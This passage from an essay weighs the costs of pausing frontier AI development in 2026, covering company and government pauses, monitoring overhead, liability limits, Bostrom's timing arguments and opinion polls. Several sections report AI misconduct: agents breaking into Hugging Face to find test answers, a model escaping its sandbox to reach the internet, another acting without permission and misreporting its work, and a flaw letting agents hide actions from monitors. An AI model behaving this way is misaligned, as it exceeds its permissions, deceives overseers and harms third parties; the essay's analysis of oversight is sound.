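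Another proposal came from Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article sharply critical of the company, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October 2026. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The July break-in would probably have fallen below that threshold. Two days after the leak, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the part about state laws. The following month, Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

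### The forced withdrawal of two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. The order took effect immediately and included foreigners inside the United States. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it could not reliably determine users' nationalities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported in Fortune the next day that Fable was back.

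Nobody seems to have measured how the withdrawal affected users. The Italian method would not work, because every country lost the models on the same day. Researchers could compare Anthropic's customers with users of rival models, but some customers will have switched to those rivals, which would make the comparison less reliable. There is also almost no record of normal use before the withdrawal, since Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier, according to Quartz (2026).

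The loss to most users was probably small for the same reason. They went back to the models they had been using the week before. If Fable made a programmer 5 percent more productive than its predecessor did, that programmer would lose a little over half a day's work by going without it for 13 working days. The damage to planning may last longer. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality, and businesses may hesitate to depend on a model that a government can switch off overnight.

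The effect on safety is just as hard to measure. Quartz reported that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the models for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then identified a cybersecurity risk, and Anthropic added safeguards against it while the models were offline. These safeguards were an improvement, though some users complained afterwards that Fable had got worse. But safeguards on customers' requests do not address what a model does on its own. In late July Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a British cybersecurity test.

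### Pauses that companies chose

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no total.

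It did report that monitoring its models more closely uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the computing being monitored. If a quarter of a laboratory's chips did monitored work, monitoring would take up another 5 percent of its compute for as long as the practice lasted. Halting everything for two weeks would lose about 4 percent of a year's compute, so the permanent monitoring could easily take up more compute than was lost in the pause that introduced it.

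The pause also slowed a product, but by an unknown amount. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported its release on 3 September. Nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have come out, so the 27 days between the announcement and the release don't measure the delay.

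*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after its own agents misbehaved. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that product teams stopped developing new features and that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. But Nolan dates the start of those moves to April, three months before the incidents, so Anthropic would have given up some product work anyway. The two companies' halts probably overlapped. If so, each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone, and their experience is weak evidence of how much a company would lose by pausing while its rivals continue.

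OpenAI paused training again in September. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company was also reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place and expected to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

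The halt lasted about six days. Around the same time, OpenAI dropped its plan to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Tests had shown that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", again without giving a figure.

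Anthropic's latest delay, which did not follow an accident, pushed back the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period for new models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and security. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Lifland's simulation suggests that the six-week delay will hardly slow capability progress, so the company may lose little by it.

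### Who can check the dates

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. The waiting period has the same weakness, since Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and such work may use the new model at once. The newsletter quotes Amodei's remark that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

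There is some outside evidence that the delay happened. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its stock market listing documents, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could lead to lawsuits, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the shares that same day. Nobody can separate the two effects, so the rise is at most weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost the company little.

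OpenAI's dates are no easier to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October. Unless OpenAI had announced the restart earlier, outsiders did not know for three weeks whether the pause was still on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

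Evaluators inside the companies could confirm the dates by reading the logs of which jobs ran on which chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host such evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators do not get access to everything an employee can see, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has begun to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changes over time. A long pause in pretraining should appear in these figures as a gap or a flat stretch, if OpenAI keeps publishing them and outsiders can reproduce them.

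### Harm averted

Economists could measure the effects on releases, apps and investment because GitHub, Google's store and financial databases record all three. Prevented break-ins are not recorded in this way, and the companies have instead reported the safety work they did. Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used across the web, so the pause probably made other people's systems safer too.

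Outsiders have checked little of this. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

The September escape is the best available test of what the first pause achieved. In August OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs with tools on its stronger models, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The new monitoring worked, but staff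 seem to have missed their deadline, and the safeguards had not kept the model off the internet.

OpenAI could get a better estimate from its own records by counting agents' attempts to leave their environments per thousand training runs, before and after each change in safeguards. It would have to account for newer models being better at escaping, for instance by running an older model under both the old and new safeguards.

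## Who bears the costs

So far, bans and pauses have mostly meant a few days' lost work for programmers and some lost sales for companies. A catastrophe or a delay of many years would affect everyone, but not equally. Moving too fast would often do the most harm to people who would lose the least from waiting.

| Group | What neglecting safety could cost them | What delay could cost them |
|---|---|---|
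| The old and ill | Their few remaining years | Many more years, if better medicine comes too late |
| The young | Most of a lifetime | Little, if they live to see the benefits anyway |
| People not yet born | Any chance of existing, if humanity dies out | Very little |
| Poor countries | Harm from systems they did not build | Later cures and growth |
| Workers | Sudden job losses, with no time to retrain | Later pay rises and easier work |
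| Users | Faulty products and stolen data | Later improvements |
| Small AI companies | Break-ins by other companies' agents | Rules that only large companies can afford |
| Leading AI companies | Lawsuits and forced withdrawals | Lost sales, and a lost lead if rivals carry on |

Many people belong to groups with opposite interests. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). If he plans to retire at 65, a seven-year delay would protect his income until then, but a medical advance delayed by seven years might come too late for him. In an October poll reported by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk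 that AI would eliminate many jobs.

### People who can wait and people who cannot

Bostrom's timing models use the average death rate of everyone alive, but he also considers how the best launch date differs from person to person. In the earlier example, the risk of a fatal launch starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year. Under the simple rule that counts only the chance of reaching a safe launch, someone with a life expectancy of 10 more years should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 should want to wait about twelve and a half years, until the risk is 14 percent. Bostrom adds that people with miserable lives also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

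He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off, their wish for an early date should count for more, and the optimal delay is shorter.

The size of the effect depends on how much extra weight people with fewer years left get. In a population where half the people have an average of 10 years left and the other half have 60, the rule recommends waiting about 3.8 years and launching at a risk of 34 percent if everyone counts equally. If the people with 10 years left count double, the wait falls to about two years and the risk at launch rises to 41 percent. This would be worse for the younger half, who would have preferred a launch at 14 percent risk.

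Bostrom argues that people in poor countries are less able to wait, because their lower life expectancy outweighs their younger age. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap is much narrower for the average number of years people now alive have left, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

This supports an early date only if the benefits reach poor countries quickly. If they took 20 years to arrive, someone there with an average of 30 years left to live would have only about an even chance of surviving to receive them, but a fatal launch would kill that person on the same day as everyone else. Bostrom says that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but his paper leaves that question out.

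Whether the old are worse off depends on how one compares lives. They have fewer years left but have already lived more. Bostrom thinks years already lived should not count against anyone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the younger one should have the stronger claim.

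The view that most threatens Bostrom's argument is what he calls the "full cup", on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. For a 20-year-old who can expect to live 47 of the 50 years before turning 70, a successful launch could add at most three years that count. On length of life alone, the gamble is then worth taking only if the risk of extinction is below 6 percent, compared with 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model. Most old people would have little to gain or lose. He accepts that it would then be best to wait significantly longer. But if life after the launch were twice as good, the 20-year-old's limit would rise to 53 percent.

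Bostrom rejects the idea that extra years matter less to people who have already had a full life, because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their time, but it concerns one more year of life rather than centuries. Someone could also agree that an 80-year-old's extra years are valuable and still think that a child's first 70 matter more.

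People not yet born have the clearest interest in waiting, because none of them can die during the delay. In the earlier example, the best launch date was 39 years away, at a risk of 1 percent, when only humanity's survival counted. Some versions of the person-affecting view, unlike the one in Bostrom's paper, include people who will be born whatever anyone decides, but there may be few such people. Greaves argues that helping someone across a road can change which children are conceived. If so, a global pause would surely change almost all future conceptions.

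Delay could still harm old people in practice. Bostrom points out that the people who control a launch might never be very old or very sick. Each generation of leaders would then find it sensible to wait a few more decades.

### Why those who choose the pace do not pay for all of it

Economists call a cost external if it falls on people who had no part in the decision. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were looking for answers to a test OpenAI had set them, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Hugging Face had nothing to gain from the test, but it had to deal with the break-in. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, mentions similar breaches at private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. Amodei calls the economic damage from the July incident minimal, so these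 costs have been small so far.

Safety work can also pass costs on to others. After a flaw like the one OpenAI found in Brotli is corrected, the organisations that use the tool still have to install the new version. Volunteers maintain many such tools in their spare time. If an AI reported 500 flaws in one of them and each took four hours to check and repair, the volunteers would face 2,000 hours of work, about a year of a full-time job, while the company that ran the AI would pay only for the search. The repairs make everyone safer, but whoever finds the flaws has little reason to consider whether anyone has time to fix them.

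Courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause only up to a point, because limited liability means shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose a company could earn an extra $20 billion by skipping some safety work, and this added a 1 percent chance of an accident killing a million people. At Jones's value of $250,000 for a year of life, and with 40 years lost per victim, the accident would cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, five times the extra profit.

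Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at its stock market listing at about $1.5 trillion. If the company in the example were worth that much, its owners could lose at most that amount in the accident, an expected loss of at most $15 billion, so skipping the safety work would still be profitable. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and the victims of a smaller disaster would receive even less than $1.5 trillion, because much of a company's market value consists of future profits that would vanish after the disaster.

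Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $1.5 trillion might barely be able to pay for that, but a start-up with a stolen or copied model could not. The threat of lawsuits therefore deters companies least when the potential harm is largest and the company is smallest, which is a reason to require safeguards in advance instead of relying on compensation.

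The heads of AI companies bear some of the risk of human extinction, since they would die like everyone else. But a company head who believes a rival would build the same system anyway will not feel safer if they stop. Axios reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

Companies also don't collect all the benefits of their work, which is a reason to expect them to move too slowly. A company that helps cure a disease earns the price of the drug, but the extra years of life are usually worth far more than that to patients. This would be a good argument for subsidising AI if there were no danger. Given the danger, the best pace depends on whether the benefits companies don't collect are larger than the damage they don't pay for. That depends on the same probabilities that Bostrom and his critics disagree about.

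### Do leading companies gain from a slowdown?

Leading companies do not bear the full risk, so it seems odd that their heads have asked for limits. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. It answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, mainly because it keeps out competitors.

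Some of the evidence fits this theory. A testing rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would hardly matter to a company with revenue of $50 billion, but would ruin one with revenue of $20 million. The American Conservative argues that such burdens would stifle new companies and might also hurt open-source models, which anyone can download. It adds that Open Philanthropy, a foundation, helps fund METR, one of the evaluators Amodei wants inside companies. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

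Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for pacing in September, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and reporting two profitable quarters in a row. A general slowdown can lengthen a lead. If a rival is six months behind and both companies halve their speed, the rival needs twelve months to reach the point where the leader is now. If only the leader halves its speed, the rival catches up after twelve months. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

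Foreign critics also suspect a national motive. China's Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in AI.

Amodei was already asking the Senate for testing and auditing of AI in 2023, before his company took the lead. His September proposals cover frontier companies, so they would leave out most start-ups, though not one that was about to catch up. Some people who share his fears have given up good jobs over them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. His resignation is hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead.

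The motives also matter less than the rules. The Financial Times column in The Irish Times calls it natural to suspect motives such as a wish for a cheaper race or a "cosy cartel", but argues that governments rightly regulate banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, which can also do huge damage. A drug company may well like rules that keep out its smaller rivals, but its drugs still need to be tested.

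Self-interest matters most in deciding who writes and enforces the rules. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues in The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. She supports a pause but wants the government to call it and set up an independent regulator with its own experts. Governments could limit the benefit to leading companies by exempting small developers from fixed costs and paying evaluators from a public fund.

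### What people say about the pace

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of 5,119 adults said so in February, while 19 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent too slow. In a late September Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was moving too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow.

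The exact figure depends on the answers offered. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent saying "too fast" in early May, and another YouGov poll found 65 percent a few weeks later. The answers add up to 100 percent in the first poll and about 88 percent in the second, so the second probably let people say they were not sure, which alone could explain the drop.

Support for a pause depends even more on how the question is worded. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67 percent of 1,509 American adults in favour and 16 percent against. Respondents were told that "some experts have proposed" a temporary pause on systems that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Support was lower in Politico's September 2026 poll of 2,064 Americans, which included the benefits of continuing in the answer options. According to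 The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent chose to pause because AI is already good enough, and 31 percent chose to continue for the sake of significant benefits.

The same poll surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that 55 to 65 percent in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Some people who saw such a risk therefore did not support a pause.

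Support for a ban may depend on the alternatives voters are given. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters backed a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, when asked to support or oppose it. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, instead asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safeguards beat a ban on more powerful systems, and also beat no regulation. The two results are compatible, because a voter could support the bill and still prefer safeguards.

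Public preferences about the pace of AI also conflict. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 American adults surveyed wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

### Do the old want to hurry?

If people followed the interests that Bostrom describes, older people would be keener on speed, and some polls show this pattern. In the Associated Press poll, 70 percent of people under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60 percent of those 60 and over. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* also found that voters under 30 were more likely to favour caution and those 65 and over were more likely to favour speed.

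Other polls found the opposite. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 79 percent of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast in YouGov's early May poll, more than in any other group. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 91 percent of baby boomers and 74 percent of Generation Z preferred slower development in a 2025 Harris poll. The wording may explain some of the difference. Fox asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead of countries like China, while Harris asked them to choose between slower progress and the risk of mistakes.

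Even in the Associated Press poll, a clear majority of older people thought AI was moving too fast. This does not refute Bostrom, who says that people's stated preferences may not match their interests. Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren, or may expect less benefit or more danger from AI than Bostrom does. But he cannot claim to speak for them, since most seem to want the opposite of what he thinks would be good for them.

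### What researchers say

AI researchers are more divided than the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. According to The Decoder, about 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority, but respondents disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better, and 27 percent thought the existing pace was appropriate. In a later survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent supported it.

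Smaller surveys give similar results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found little consensus among 111 AI professionals on when to build artificial general intelligence. Only about ten of them were safety researchers, who mostly answered "eventually, but not soon". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that almost 40 percent of 103 researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems in October 2026. With so small a sample, the true figure could easily be 30 or 50 percent, so the survey cannot show whether the summer's break-ins changed researchers' minds. The 1,200 laboratory employees who signed July's statement chose to do so, so their number doesn't show what their colleagues think.

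None of these polls can show whether a slowdown would make AI safer, since that depends on what laboratories and rival countries would do with the time. The questions also did not ask people to weigh a particular risk against a particular length of delay, so support for a "pause" could mean six months or thirty years. Polls also count a mildly worried person and someone dying of an incurable disease equally, although the second has much more at stake.

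### Who has to agree?

Häggström thinks that building superintelligence is so risky that it needs people's informed consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers too much, so he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He calls Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist".

Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the omission of consent more awkward, because surgeons ask their patients first. A majority vote is not consent in the medical sense either. If 60 percent of the patients on a ward agreed to a dangerous operation, no surgeon would perform it on the other 40 percent. A global majority in favour could still put billions of people at risk without their agreement, including children too young to be asked.

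Supporters of speed can also apply this argument to delay. People with a fatal illness have not agreed to wait for a cure, and healthy voters could outvote them every year. Häggström's answer would probably have to rely on a moral distinction between killing people and letting them die, which not everyone accepts.

A vote would also need to specify what people were agreeing to. People who accept a 1 percent risk have not accepted a 20 percent risk, and expert estimates of the danger differ by more than that. Because nobody knows the actual risk, the public could not give informed consent to a specific figure, but it could agree to a procedure, such as independent tests and a maximum risk that an elected body sets and revises.

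The existing polls fall far short of Häggström's standard. Politico's poll covered six rich countries that together have about 8 percent of the world's population. People in India, Nigeria and Indonesia would also die in an extinction, and they might wait longest for the cures, but none of these polls included them.
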